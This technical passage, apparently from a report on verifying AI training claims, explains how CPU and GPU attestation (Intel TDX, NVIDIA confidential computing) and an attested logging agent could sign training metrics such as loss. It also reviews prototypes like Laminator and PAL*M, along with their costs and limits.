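GPUs contain performance counters, which record events such as executed instructions and memory accesses. Signed totals from these counters would help a verifier check a logged throughput, or check an estimate of total computation against a threshold such as Illinois's 10^26 operations. They would also be a ready-made version of the activity meters that some researchers have proposed for verifying AI development.

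In confidential mode, the hardware disables all performance counters to prevent side-channel attacks, according to an article in ACM Queue, a computing magazine. In these attacks, a spy learns about a secret computation from indirect signs such as its pattern of memory use. For developers who need to tune their programs, NVIDIA provides a variant called DevTools mode, which enables the counters that profiling tools require, according to a forum answer in *Is "CC mode = on" available?*. But DevTools mode shows up in the GPU's report, and NVIDIA warns that a GPU started in it will fail attestation.

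A developer can therefore have working counters or a passing report, but not both. Even in DevTools mode, the counts would be unsigned because no claim includes them. This is because NVIDIA chose to protect renters, who want to hide their GPU activity from the machine's operator, whereas a verifier of training logs wants to see that activity. A chip could perhaps satisfy both by signing coarse totals and giving them only to the CVM, but NVIDIA's claims don't include such totals.

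The August 2025 software did not support the usual CUDA function for measuring the time between two events on the GPU. In a later post, NVIDIA describes a library that reads the GPU's global timer register instead. A measured training program could use the same register to calculate its throughput. Slowing the server's clock would then no longer double the figure as it did in the earlier example. The verifier would still have to trust the program to report the time correctly, because the GPU doesn't sign the timer's value.

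### Joining the CPU quote and the GPU report

A verifier needs evidence from both the CPU and the GPU, because the GPU cannot identify the program and the CPU cannot attest to the GPU. Composite attestation combines this evidence into a single result. Intel (2026) describes how its service, Intel Trust Authority, does this. A client program collects a TDX quote from the CVM and a report from each GPU, up to eight per request. Intel's service checks the quote and forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's verification service, which returns a signed token with its claims. Intel's service then checks that token and embeds it in its own token.

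A verifier has to read the individual claims in the final token, because Intel can sign a token even when the evidence did not pass. In one of Intel's examples, the GPU's measurements did not match the reference values. Even a token with only positive results doesn't automatically show that the GPU is attached to that CVM. The strength of the link between them depends on what each device signed.

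The weakest link is a shared nonce. If the CPU and the GPU both sign n, both answered the same request. But n is not secret, so a CPU in one building and a GPU in another could do this equally well. A stronger method, similar to that of *PAL\*M*, puts a hash of the GPU's report, G, into REPORTDATA together with the hash of the log entry:

σ = Sign(m, H(n ‖ G ‖ H(r)))

One CPU signature then covers the measured program m, the GPU report G and the logged loss. It proves that the program in the CVM had G when it asked for the quote, but not that the GPU that issued G computed the loss, because the program could have received a valid report from a GPU it never used.

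The final link is the encrypted session that the driver in the CVM sets up with the GPU. If the driver checks that the GPU at the other end of this session is the one that signed G, then data that decrypts correctly must have come from that GPU. No outsider can observe this check, so the verifier has to infer from the CPU's measurements that a trustworthy driver carried it out.

Intel's documentation does not specify which of these links its service uses. In its sample token, two GPUs have the same nonce, while the CPU section has a separate nonce field with a different value. Intel also does not recommend using the GPU nonce in a customer's acceptance rules, and it allows the GPU to be on a remote server. Even if both results are positive, an auditor should probably treat such a token as two separate checks, unless the client software demonstrably binds the CPU and GPU evidence together.

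Red Hat describes a design that appears to bind the GPU evidence more tightly to the CPU evidence. Its software treats the CPU evidence as primary and the GPU evidence as additional, and its sample token lists the GPU evidence inside the CPU's runtime data. If the CPU quote contains a hash of that runtime data, as the layout suggests, then the CPU's signature also covers the GPU report. Red Hat also relies on NVIDIA to check GPU measurements by default. Under that default, NVIDIA issues the GPU's keys, publishes the reference values and decides whether the GPU passes. Intel offers a local verifier as an alternative to NVIDIA's online check, but the local verifier still needs manifests and certificate status from NVIDIA.

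Engineers from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA have proposed a common format for the result. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) defines a token for TDX machines with NVIDIA GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud. It is an individual IETF draft with no formal standing as a standard. The token's most useful claim for a verifier is `ear_all_submods_bound`, which is "true", "false" or "unknown" depending on whether the components are provably bound to each other. The claim is optional, and the draft doesn't specify how the verification service should establish it.

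The draft also states its assumptions openly, and several of them fit a training run badly:

- The set of CPUs and GPUs stays fixed after setup. If an operator adds a GPU, the machine needs a completely new attestation.
- The token describes the machine only at the moment when the evidence was collected.
- The format does not model how data should flow in a particular workload, so it has no place for a claim such as "this GPU computed the loss".
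- Each GPU keeps confidential data to itself and does not share it with other GPUs over links such as NVLink.

The last assumption excludes ordinary multi-GPU training, in which GPUs exchange gradients after every step.

The draft's sample token shows another reason to look beyond the overall rating. The token lists the CPU as "affirming" but gives the processor's security status as "OutOfDate" and cites two Intel security advisories. Azure customers may reasonably accept a machine that is a patch behind, but a verifier who distrusts the machine's owner has more reason to reject it, because the owner may have left the flaw unpatched on purpose.

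### Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin

An attestation report for a single GPU is of limited use for a large model. The hardware generation determines how far the evidence extends to groups of GPUs.

At first, a CVM could use only one Hopper GPU. NVIDIA later added Protected PCIe, a mode in which one CVM can use eight Hopper GPUs and the four NVSwitches that connect them. The GPUs encrypt their traffic with the CVM, but not the traffic they send each other over NVLink. Gu and colleagues attribute this to performance considerations, citing an NVIDIA presentation. The gap is serious for a training metric. If eight GPUs compute their shares of the loss and average them over NVLink, someone able to tamper with the links or switches could insert the impossible value of −97.59 from the earlier example, and all eight GPUs would still have valid reports.

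Blackwell, the next generation, supports encryption on NVLink. In August 2025, NVIDIA still limited confidential mode on Blackwell to one GPU per CVM, but by mid-2026 it described its HGX B200 and B300 systems as supporting up to eight GPUs with NVLink encryption. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing definitions* lists separate settings for Protected PCIe and "NVLE", presumably short for NVLink encryption. A verifier should therefore find out which mode a server used, as well as how many GPUs passed.

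Other software has not always kept up with the hardware. In May 2026, Red Hat allowed only one confidential GPU per container, although ordinary containers could have several. Red Hat described Rubin as the third generation with confidential computing, but said support for it was still to come.

Runs that span many servers need more than NVLink encryption. In a run of 1,000 GPUs with eight per CVM, a verifier would need 125 composite tokens and some evidence about the network between the servers. Confidential mode in the August 2025 software is incompatible with GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read GPU memory directly. Gradients sent to another server therefore have to pass through the CVM. This slows the run but helps the verifier, because a measured program handles the traffic and can encrypt it before it reaches the network card.

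Hopper and Blackwell GPUs currently exchange data with the CVM through a "bounce buffer", a shared area of ordinary memory where each side leaves encrypted data for the other. The planned replacement, Trusted I/O, gives an approved GPU direct access to the CVM's private memory over an encrypted connection on PCIe, the standard link between a processor and its add-on devices. Intel's version is TDX Connect and AMD's is SEV-TIO. A trusted component on the CPU side authenticates the GPU, checks its measurements and passes the evidence to the CVM, which decides whether to accept the GPU. The processor then controls which device can reach the private memory.

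This would strengthen composite attestation, because the binding between CVM and GPU would depend less on the driver. Gu and colleagues report that Linux gained initial support for link encryption and device authentication in February 2026, with more to follow. Even then, the evidence would identify the device and its firmware, but not the program that computed the loss.

### AMD, Google and Amazon accelerators

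The composite formats described above work only with NVIDIA's accelerators. Intel lists Hopper and Blackwell as supported, the GPU claims in Kostal and colleagues come from NVIDIA's verifier, and Red Hat has tested two NVIDIA models. AMD appears in Red Hat's design only as the maker of the CPU. An outsider cannot use any of these formats to attest an AMD Instinct GPU, a Google TPU or an AWS Trainium chip.

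A developer who trains on those chips would have to supply evidence in another format, and the verifier would have to learn who issues the keys, what the chip measures and whether its report has room for outside data. Until the verifier knows this, the cautious approach is to treat the accelerator as untrusted and recompute a sample of its work, as in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*.

The vendor's identity also matters. If a developer rents Trainium chips, Amazon's statement about them could still be useful, because Amazon is a separate company. If Google trained a model on its own TPUs, it would be certifying the keys that sign its own metrics, which is the problem raised earlier.

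Trusted I/O could eventually reduce the dependence on vendor-specific formats, because its protocols for authenticating a device and encrypting its link are not specific to NVIDIA. Other chip makers may also have more freedom to change what they measure. Gu and colleagues note that researchers have explored confidential computing on less common AI chips, where they could modify the hardware more easily than on a commercial GPU. Designers of such chips could add a hash of the loaded program to the report, which is the most important item missing from NVIDIA's.

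## How an attested logging agent would work

A GPU's report does not identify the program that computed a loss, so software inside the CVM has to link the two. An attested logging agent is a measured program in the CVM that records each metric as it arrives from the GPU and has the processor sign the log. The protocol below, for Intel TDX and NVIDIA GPUs, combines documented parts but does not describe an existing product.

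### The protocol

Before the run, the owner and the verifier agree on a run identifier, a set of reference values and a schedule for quotes. If a training step takes five seconds and the verifier wants a quote every ten minutes, each quote covers 120 steps, and the hundredth quote covers steps 11,881 to 12,000.

1. **Launch a measured CVM.** The TDX module hashes the CVM's initial contents into MRTD. The run-time registers then record the kernel, its command-line options and the initial file system, according to Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*. The command line matters because its options can switch off kernel protections. The boot image should include the agent, so that it is running before any training code.
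2. **Attest the GPUs.** The agent sends each GPU a nonce, checks the report that comes back, and keeps a hash G of all the reports. NVIDIA's attestation software does not mark a GPU as ready automatically, so the agent can withhold work until its own checks pass.
3. **Load measured code and settings.** Before starting the training program, the agent hashes the program, its libraries, its settings and a fingerprint of the dataset, and extends RTMR[3] with the result. The fingerprint can be the top of a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes in which one value fixes every block of data below it. Guo, Paverd and colleagues (2026), in *ExclaveFL*, use such trees for both datasets and code, and check each block when a program reads it. The agent then doesn't have to read terabytes of text before the run starts.
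4. **Read the metric.** The training program passes the loss to the agent in the same call that fetches it from the GPU. The agent writes a record r(t) with the step number t, the loss, the token count, the time and a hash of the batch.
5. **Chain the records.** The agent computes h(t) = H(h(t−1) ‖ r(t)). The starting value h(0) is a hash of the run identifier, the settings and G. The latest value is the chain head.
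6. **Fill REPORTDATA.** The verifier sends a nonce n, and the agent computes D = H(h(t) ‖ run identifier ‖ n). With SHA-512 as the hash function, D fills the 64 bytes exactly.
7. **Obtain a quote.** The agent requests a report from the TDX module and has the quoting enclave convert it. It sends the verifier the quote, the 120 new records and any new GPU reports.
8. **Verify.** The verifier recomputes the chain from the last head it accepted, recomputes D with its own nonce, checks the quote's signature and compares the registers with the reference values. It also checks the GPU reports against G.

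If the owner later changes the loss at step 11,950 from 2.35 to 2.25, every head from that step onwards changes, and the log no longer matches the hundredth quote. Deleting or reordering records has the same effect. However, the chain does not protect records added since the last quote. An owner who wants to hide the last few minutes of records can claim that the server crashed before the next quote, and the verifier will see only that a quote is missing.

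Crashes are common in long runs, so the protocol needs a rule for restarts. The new CVM could begin its chain with a record of the last quoted head and the hash of the checkpoint, the saved copy of the weights from which training resumes. Engineers also go back to an older checkpoint on purpose, for instance after a sudden jump in the loss. The verifier would then see two branches from one head. The chain makes such a repeat visible if the first attempt had already produced a quote, but doesn't prevent it.

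The nonce shows that a quote is recent, and it can also let the verifier check the log's timestamps against its own clock. If the agent adds each nonce to the chain as a record, it can't have computed any later head before the verifier sent that nonce. For example, if the owner made the server's clock run at half speed, the log would have 300 seconds between two nonces that the verifier had sent 600 seconds apart.

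This works only if the verifier chooses the nonces. In PAL\*M, Chantasantitam and colleagues separate the party that requests a quote from the verifiers who check it later, which suits a published model with many users. But an owner who requested the quotes could choose every nonce and produce the whole series in advance. In *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026), outside validators send a fresh nonce in every round and reject any quote that doesn't contain it, which is closer to what a training log needs.

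A quote identifies the software loaded in the CVM, but not the program that requested it. On Linux, programs request TDX reports through the device file `/dev/tdx-guest` (*TDX Guest API Documentation*, Linux kernel documentation). Any program with permission to open that file could submit the head of an invented chain and receive a quote with the right measurements. The measured system configuration therefore has to allow only the agent to open the file, and an auditor has to check that it does.

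The stages contribute to the four claims behind a signed metric as follows:

| Stage | Genuine hardware | Known code | Origin | Declared training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch the CVM | | Firmware, kernel and agent | | |
| Attest the GPUs | The GPUs | GPU firmware | Identifies the chips that should supply the loss | |
| Load code and settings | | Training program | | Model size, settings and dataset |
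| Read the metric | | | Takes the loss from the GPU session | Hash of the batch |
| Chain the records | | | | Order of the steps |
| Fill REPORTDATA and obtain a quote | The processor | Signs the registers that identify the code | Ties the records to the CVM | |

Evidence of a log's origin still depends on the measured code behaving as the auditor expects. Declared training also requires a hash of the finished weights, recorded at the end of the run, to tie the log to the model the developer released.

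### Why one quote at start-up is not enough

A quote from the start of a run can only identify the program that will produce the loss, because the loss doesn't exist yet. Guo and colleagues raise this objection to earlier uses of TEEs in federated learning, in which several organizations train a shared model without pooling their data. Such a quote usually omits the dataset too, so an auditor would have to repeat the training to check a claim about the finished model.

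Asking for more quotes does not by itself solve the problem, because TDX does not rehash the CVM's memory for each quote. A quote from step 12,000 contains the same code measurements as one from step 1, even if somebody has altered the running program in between. A change in the version field TEE_TCB_SVN_2 may be innocent, since this field changes if the administrator updates the TDX module during the run. The corresponding field for the module at launch stays the same.

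An owner might alter a running program through a bug in approved code. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) points to known vulnerabilities in PyTorch, TensorFlow and pickle, a Python file format that can run code when a program loads it. The owner supplies the checkpoints and data files that the training program reads, so this is a realistic route into the CVM.

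Run-time attestation adds evidence about what happened after launch. In the protocol above, that evidence is the chain head in REPORTDATA. ExclaveFL records more detail. Each of its signed records contains hashes of a computation's inputs, code and outputs, so an auditor can match the outputs of one computation with the inputs of the next and find any place where the data changed in between. Guo and colleagues define such a record as proof that the stated code carried out the stated computation at least once, so an owner could still run the same training five times and submit the best-looking log. Live nonces make this harder, because the owner has to commit to one chain during the run.

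*EnclaveX* and EVOLVE are designed to check the running program as well. *EnclaveX* (2026) adds a module to the CVM's kernel that hashes machine-learning programs while they run and signs the result. This would probably reveal a replaced program, but not a changed number in the program's memory.

EVOLVE, the system in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage*, provides "proof of execution", evidence that a particular operation ran and that nothing else wrote to its output. It rewrites a program so that almost every memory write, and every jump to an address computed at run time, passes through a monitor in the CVM's firmware. If code from outside the requested operation writes to the output, the monitor sets a flag to 0. The signed report includes this flag and the hashes of the input and output.

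That is close to what a verifier would want for a loss value, but EVOLVE works only for programs that run entirely on the CPU, because its monitor can't track what a GPU writes to memory. It is also designed for programs that run directly on the firmware, while NVIDIA's drivers need an operating-system kernel. For GPU training, a verifier must currently rely on periodic quotes and on an audit of the code for bugs that an owner could exploit.

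### Which key should sign the log

The protocol uses a hardware quote for each batch of records, but giving the agent its own signing key would be faster. The agent generates a key pair when it starts, puts a hash of the public key in REPORTDATA and obtains a single quote. It then signs every record with the private key. Each signature takes well under a millisecond on a modern processor and doesn't involve the quoting enclave. The verifier checks the one quote and then only ordinary signatures.

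The private key is vulnerable because it stays in the CVM's memory for the whole run. If it leaks through a software bug or a side channel, the thief can sign any record on any computer, and the key will still match the original quote. Guo and colleagues describe the same danger for encrypted connections, where a participant who extracts an attested session key can send arbitrary model updates and still appear correctly attested. AMD's separate coprocessor doesn't prevent this, because it protects only the root key, not the keys that software holds in the CVM.

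Unlike a cloud customer, the owner would benefit from a leaked key, has weeks to try to extract it, and has no reason to report the leak. With the key, the owner could fabricate a complete loss curve on a laptop.

A ratchet would limit the damage from a stolen key. The agent regularly replaces its key and destroys the old one, so a thief can't use the stolen key to sign records from before the last replacement. A ratchet doesn't protect records made after the theft. Liu and Sharma use ratcheted signatures in their chain of training records.

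If each batch gets its own hardware quote, the CVM needs no logging key that the owner could steal, but other secrets remain. On TDX, the quoting enclave keeps its signing key in protected memory on the main processor, and researchers have attacked such enclaves through side channels. On SEV-SNP, the report key never leaves the coprocessor, but the CVM holds other keys that protect its messages to the coprocessor. An owner who stole those message keys could presumably request reports containing invented data, though only from that server and only while the CVM existed. Guo and colleagues propose replacing the message keys with a memory page that only the CVM and the coprocessor can access. AMD would have to change its firmware to support this.

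The hardware quote is the better choice for a log that its owner might want to forge, and it adds little overhead if the batches are large. The agent can also combine the two methods by signing each record immediately with its own key and obtaining a quote for the chain head every ten minutes. A stolen key would then be useful only for forging records that no quote covered yet, and those forgeries would not match the next genuine quote.

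### The cost on one server

If each quote stops training for q seconds, and there are T seconds of training between quotes, the run takes longer by a fraction q/T. One second is a reasonable assumption for q, since PAL\*M took between 0.7 and 1.6 seconds for the CPU and GPU evidence together.

A one-second quote every ten minutes adds 1/600, or about 0.17%, to training time. A three-week run would need 3,024 quotes and lose about 50 minutes. A quote after every five-second step adds 1/5, or 20%, so the same run would take more than four extra days. But the ten-minute interval leaves more records waiting for a hardware signature, and a crash just before a quote would leave almost 120 steps unsigned.

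These figures depend heavily on the hardware. Guo and colleagues obtained a signed report from AMD's coprocessor in under 7 milliseconds. At that speed, producing a report after every step would add only about 0.14% to training time.

Training doesn't have to stop for the full second on TDX either. In EVOLVE's tests, a single call to the TDX module, which produces the local report, took about 0.02 milliseconds. The agent could make that call between two steps and let the quoting enclave convert the report into a quote while training continues. It would have to repeat the call only if an update changed the MAC key in the meantime.

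Hashing can take longer than signing because hashing time grows with the size of the data. In Guo and colleagues' test, hashing 1 GB took 687 milliseconds. At that rate, one machine would need over two minutes to hash the weights of a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each. If 1,024 servers each hashed a separate share, they would need about 0.13 seconds, not counting the time to move the weights out of the GPUs. It makes sense to hash the full weights only at checkpoints and to use a fingerprint that takes less computation in between, such as Liu and Sharma's.

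### The cost on 1,024 servers

For 1,024 servers with eight GPUs each, one round of complete evidence consists of 1,024 CPU quotes and 8,192 GPU reports. At one round every ten minutes, the verifier receives 147,456 quotes and about 1.18 million GPU reports a day, or roughly 15 signed items per second. Checking the signatures should be manageable, since Guo and colleagues' auditor took 19 seconds to process synthetic records for 100 participants and 1,000 rounds on a small virtual machine. The verifier can ask for far fewer GPU reports, one at start-up and another after each reset, if it trusts the driver in the CVM to notice resets.

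Timing could be a bigger problem. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) describes the most common way to divide a run, in which every GPU processes its own batch and all of them combine their gradients before the step ends. A server that pauses for a quote therefore delays the other 1,023. If each server timed its quote independently within the ten minutes, almost all of the 120 steps would include a pause and take about a second longer. The overhead would rise from 0.17% to roughly 20%, the same as if every server requested a quote after every step. The servers should therefore all request their quotes after the same step, or convert their reports in the background.

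A design with less overhead would use one quote for the entire run. Each agent would send its chain head to a coordinating CVM, which would combine all 1,024 heads in a Merkle tree and put the top hash in its own REPORTDATA. The verifier would then depend on the connections between the CVMs. The keys for those connections sit in CVM memory, which brings back the risk of key theft that the hardware quotes removed.

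### Attesting the average

Even 1,024 valid quotes don't prove that the logged mean of 2.31 is correct. The quote from the server that writes the log shows only that its measured program received or computed that number.

To make the loss checkable, every agent can record its own server's loss as well as the mean that came back over the network. For step 12,000, the verifier can then average the 1,024 local values and compare the result with the recorded mean, allowing a small tolerance for rounding. An impossible value from a single GPU, such as the earlier −97.59, would still be hidden in its server's average of eight, so the agents should record each GPU's loss separately.

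The gradients are much harder to check. A gradient has as many numbers as the model has parameters, so an agent can record only a hash of it, and nobody can calculate the hash of an average from the hashes of its parts. Comparing the servers' results can also miss tampering. In a ring all-reduce, the usual method, each GPU adds its share to a partial sum and passes it to its neighbor, and the finished sums then travel around the ring. If one machine alters a partial sum, all the GPUs end up with the same wrong gradient and their hashes match.

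The verifier has to rely on every machine in the ring running approved code and on nobody tampering with the traffic between them. Attested connections can provide assurance of both. Before two CVMs exchange gradients, each checks the other's attestation and refuses to connect if the measurements are wrong. *C8s* (2026) applies this to a whole cluster. It links the servers through a mesh of attested connections and includes the GPU evidence in each server's combined report. The reference values for a training run would have to include the rule for refusing connections, so that an approved program could not accept gradients from an unapproved machine.

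A mesh of this kind protects gradient averaging but gives the verifier no direct record of it. PAL\*M leaves proofs of distributed training to future work and mentions the verification burden and corrupted servers as open problems. ExclaveFL produces signed records of averaging, but for whole model updates at the end of each federated round, which happens far less often than the gradient exchange in every training step.

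### Reference values for private code

The protocol requires the verifier to have a reference value for the training program. But the training code is one of a developer's most valuable secrets, and engineers may change it every day, even during a run. Each change produces a new hash, which doesn't by itself show whether the change fixed a bug or subtracted 0.1 from every logged loss.

Reproducible builds solve part of the problem. A build is reproducible if the same source code always produces the same program, down to the last bit. An auditor can then read the source in a room that the developer controls, build the program there and compare its hash with the quote, so nothing has to leave the developer's premises. Training software is difficult to build this way because builds often include timestamps and depend on hundreds of other packages. Some training frameworks also generate GPU kernels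 while the program runs. Those kernels don't exist when the agent measures the code, so the auditor would have to approve the compiler that generates them.

Even with a reproducible build, somebody has to read the source. With escrow, the developer deposits every version with an independent party, and the verifier reads only some of them or waits until a dispute arises. Suppose a 90-day run uses a new version every day and the verifier reads five at random. If only one version falsifies the log, the verifier has a 5.6% chance of picking it. The verifier would do better to read the first version in full and then only the daily changes, which are usually short.

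The escrow agent also needs a trustworthy list of each version's hash. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, propose a transparency service that stores reference values ("golden values") for the datasets, code and models in a training pipeline. They expect both model vendors and independent parties to run such services, but here an independent party would have to, because the vendor is under suspicion. *Atlas* also relies on signed records of how software was built. If the developer's own build server signs those records, they are no better evidence than the developer's word, so the build would also need to run in an attested CVM.

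In the third approach, both sides agree on a wrapper, a small program that they have both read and that rarely changes. The wrapper contains the logging agent and starts the private training code. It hashes whatever it loads and adds each hash to the chain, much as the session key in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* signs code and data that arrive after start-up. The wrapper's reference value could stay the same for the whole run, and the verifier would never see the private code.

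However, the verifier then has much weaker evidence of where the loss came from, because the private code could give the wrapper an invented number. The wrapper could calculate the loss itself from the model's predictions, but the private code could falsify those too. During training, a language model receives a whole passage at once, including the words it is supposed to predict, and only the network's design stops it from looking ahead. The private code could remove that restriction and return near-perfect predictions. To guard against this, the wrapper could test the model on a sample of passages, giving it only the text before each predicted word.

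The wrapper also needs protection from the code it starts. EVOLVE notes that a CVM keeps out the host but does not, by default, isolate the programs inside it from each other. Unaudited private code might overwrite the wrapper's memory or request its own quotes. AMD's processors offer privilege levels inside a CVM, and ExclaveFL's prototype runs its signing component at the highest level and the training tasks at a lower one. TDX has no direct equivalent. Its closest feature requires a hypervisor inside the CVM, which slows every exit from the CVM. TDX is better at measuring the boot chain, but AMD's design is probably the better fit for a wrapper around unaudited code.

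A verifier would do best to combine the wrapper, escrow and reproducible builds. The wrapper gives a stable reference value and a dated list of every version that ran, while escrow and reproducible builds let an auditor examine the source code of any version on that list. For example, if the loss fell suspiciously on day 41, the auditor could obtain that day's source from escrow, rebuild the program and check that its hash matched the one in the chain.

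## Prototypes that attest model training

The protocol for a logging agent is a design assembled from documented parts. Researchers have built working systems that attest training, but with a different aim. Most of what these systems sign describes the data and settings that went into a run and the weights that came out.

### Laminator

Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) built *Laminator* to make model cards checkable. A model card is a short document in which a developer states how it trained a model and how well the model performs. Readers normally have to take these claims on trust. Laminator uses Intel SGX, which is older than TDX and protects a single program, in a region called an enclave, rather than a whole virtual machine.

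The training program hashes the dataset while reading it into the enclave, trains the model, hashes it and obtains a quote. This "proof of training" covers the dataset, the architecture, the training settings and the finished model. The enclave's measurement covers the Python code and its libraries.

Laminator can also sign a metric. A separate enclave loads the finished model M and a test set D, counts the correct answers and returns

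Sign(H(M), H(D), accuracy)

The proof of training contains the same H(M), so a verifier can tell that the signed accuracy belongs to the model from the attested run. Laminator requires decimal values to be text strings because rounding could turn 2.31 into 2.3100001, which has an unrelated hash.

The verifier's software lists the kinds of statement each approved enclave may make, so a program approved for reporting accuracy can't attest to a training run. A logging agent would need a similar rule, since an auditor who has read a program for one purpose hasn't checked it for others.

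Obtaining a quote took only 15 to 31 milliseconds, but training without a GPU was slow. The largest model that Duddu and colleagues trained had 14.7 million parameters. A text classifier with fewer than two million took about 59 hours to make five passes over 37,500 film reviews. Laminator also keeps the dataset in the enclave's memory, which isn't practical for language models because a single public text collection, the Pile, exceeds 800 GB.

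### What PAL\*M hashes

PAL\*M extends Laminator's method to language models on a server with Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100, and three of Laminator's four researchers worked on it. The CVM contains a function for each operation it can attest, such as training, fine-tuning or evaluation. Whoever requests a proof names the operation and supplies the inputs or their location. The CVM runs the function, hashes the inputs and outputs, and obtains one quote at the end.

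For training, Chantasantitam and colleagues specify this evidence:

- a hash of the training configuration, which sets the learning rate and similar options
- a hash of the model's architecture
- a hash of the training data
- a hash of the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens
- a hash of the final weights
- the GPU's attestation token.

These hashes make it harder to pass off a decoy run as the declared one. If an owner declared a model with 100 billion parameters but trained one with a billion, the hash of the trained model's architecture would not match the hash of the declared architecture. A hash does not show how many parameters a model has, so to make this comparison, the verifier needs either the declared architecture file or a reference hash from somebody who has read it.

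The list does not include loss, gradient norm or throughput, and nothing on it comes from the middle of the run. A run with a smooth loss curve would therefore leave the same kinds of evidence as one that nearly failed.

### Hashing records in random order

Training programs usually leave a large dataset on disk and read a few records at a time in random order, an arrangement called memory mapping. The disk is outside the CVM, so the owner could give the program one file when it computes the hash and a different one when it trains. PAL\*M avoids this by hashing each record as the program reads it for training.

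An ordinary chain of hashes would give a different result for every random order, and no reference value could match. PAL\*M therefore uses a multiset hash, which depends on the items in a collection but not on their order. It converts each record d, together with its index i, into a number and multiplies the numbers modulo a large prime q:

MSH = h(d₁ ‖ 1) × h(d₂ ‖ 2) × … × h(dₙ ‖ n) mod q

In a toy version with q = 101, suppose the three correct records, each joined to its index, convert to 7, 12 and 5.

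| What the disk delivers | Product | Remainder after division by 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Records 1, 2 and 3 | 7 × 12 × 5 = 420 | 16 |
| The same records in the order 3, 1, 2 | 5 × 7 × 12 = 420 | 16 |
| An altered record 2, which converts to 30 | 7 × 30 × 5 = 1,050 | 40 |
| Record 2's text under index 1, and record 1's under index 2 | 31 × 9 × 5 = 1,395 | 82 |

The last row shows why the index is included. Without it, an owner could swap the texts of records 1 and 2 when answering requests, and the product would stay the same. With a modulus of 101, an owner could also find a false record that fits after about a hundred attempts. PAL\*M instead uses a 2,048-bit prime, which has 617 digits.

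According to Chantasantitam and colleagues, the program has to read every record exactly once. A run that stopped partway through the data would produce a partial product that matched no published value. For partial reading they suggest a Merkle tree, which can check any record separately but needs more work per record. If a dataset's publisher has released only an ordinary hash, PAL\*M can issue a "proof of binding" that this hash and a multiset hash came from the same data. This took 337.5 seconds for one hundredth of BookCorpus, a large collection of text from novels, so the full collection would take more than nine hours. The owner has to do it only once per dataset.

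The multiset hash does not record the order in which data was read, which limits its use for a training log. In the toy example, the remainder 16 proves that the program read all three records, but not which one it read first. Likewise, PAL\*M's evidence can show that a passage was in the training data, but not that it was in the batch that produced the loss of 2.31 at step 12,000. The logging protocol therefore adds a hash of each batch.

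### How much the hashing slows training

The main training test used GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, on the full BookCorpus. When the data was in memory, training took 401.65 minutes with PAL\*M and 401.60 minutes without it on the same kind of machine. When the data was on disk, training took 425.03 minutes with PAL\*M and 401.20 minutes without it. Producing the CPU and GPU evidence took about one second in both cases. The runs without PAL\*M also ran under TDX, so the differences in training time don't include the slowdown from confidential computing itself.

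Almost all of the extra 24 minutes went into the multiset hash. Hashing took 2.44 milliseconds for each record of 1,024 tokens, compared with 43 milliseconds for the training computation. PAL\*M added at most 2.3% to the time for fine-tuning models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters, which takes more computation per record. Hashing made up more than a third of the total time when preparing a dataset, because each record needs very little other computation. A different construction based on elliptic curves roughly halved the hashing time in one test.

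Keeping the data in memory is faster but won't work for a large run. The prepared BookCorpus took up 2.74 GB for about 590 million tokens. At the same rate, ten trillion tokens would need around 47 terabytes.

The multiset hash should cope better with a large run than one would expect from the 24 minutes. The run in the earlier example processes 4 million tokens, or about 3,900 records, every 10 seconds. Hashing those records one after another at the measured speed would take 9.5 seconds, so a single processor core could just keep up with the whole cluster. In practice each server would hash its own share, and multiplying the servers' results would give the hash of the full dataset. In the toy example, one server would report 7 × 12 = 84 and another 5, and 84 × 5 again leaves a remainder of 16.

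The tests were tiny by current standards. The GPT-2 run used a single GPU and about 4 × 10^17 operations (by the common estimate of six per parameter per token), roughly 200 million times fewer than Illinois's threshold of 10^26. PAL\*M leaves distributed training to future work. Combining data hashes is the easy part, and the system has no comparable method for the gradients.

### A signed evaluation score

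PAL\*M signs a metric in its proof of evaluation. The evidence consists of hashes of the model, tokenizer, test data and resulting score, along with the GPU's token. One test ran Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The proof took 7.93 minutes with the questions in memory, compared with 7.73 minutes for the evaluation alone.

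The score is stronger evidence than a number that a training script passes to a tracker. The measured program loads the weights, runs the test and hashes the result itself, so the owner can't type in another score. But the owner could still run several evaluations and present only the best. The hashes also don't show whether the training data contained the test questions. Somebody would have to search the data to find out.

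A series of these proofs could serve as a sparse, signed learning curve. Suppose the owner saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and requests a proof of evaluation for each one on text the developer kept out of the training data. By step 12,000, the verifier would have 12 signed scores. If the logged training loss fell suddenly without a matching change in those scores, the verifier would have reason to ask why.

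The verifier would also need to know that the 12 checkpoints came from one run. PAL\*M's proof of fine-tuning takes one set of weights as input and gives another as output, so an owner could divide a run into segments and chain the proofs. Each segment would need its own portion of the data, because the program must read every record once. However, the proof's definition does not list the optimizer's internal state (the s in Liu and Sharma's equation for a valid step), so an owner could change that state between two segments without changing any listed hash.

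### What the formal proof assumes

Chantasantitam and colleagues checked PAL\*M's protocol with the Tamarin Prover, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols. Tamarin treats hashes and signatures as unbreakable and covers every way an attacker could intercept, replay or replace messages. In their model of the protocol, the attacker controls the network, the disk and the host software that carries the report to the quoting enclave.

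Tamarin confirmed all the stated properties, including that a verifier accepts a quote only if the quoting enclave signed it after checking the processor's MAC, and that the output in an accepted quote is the result of the requested operation on the inputs that the CVM loaded. The researchers checked four versions of the protocol, with data in memory or on disk and with public or secret outputs. Each check took at most 90 seconds.

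The result is useful, but it depends on what the model takes for granted:

- **The GPU belongs to the CVM.** The model treats the two as a single trusted unit and does not consider an owner who assigns a different GPU. The researchers justify this by assuming that the GPU and the CVM exchange keys before the CVM launches. That is hard to reconcile with Google Cloud's account, in which a driver inside the CVM sets up the session.
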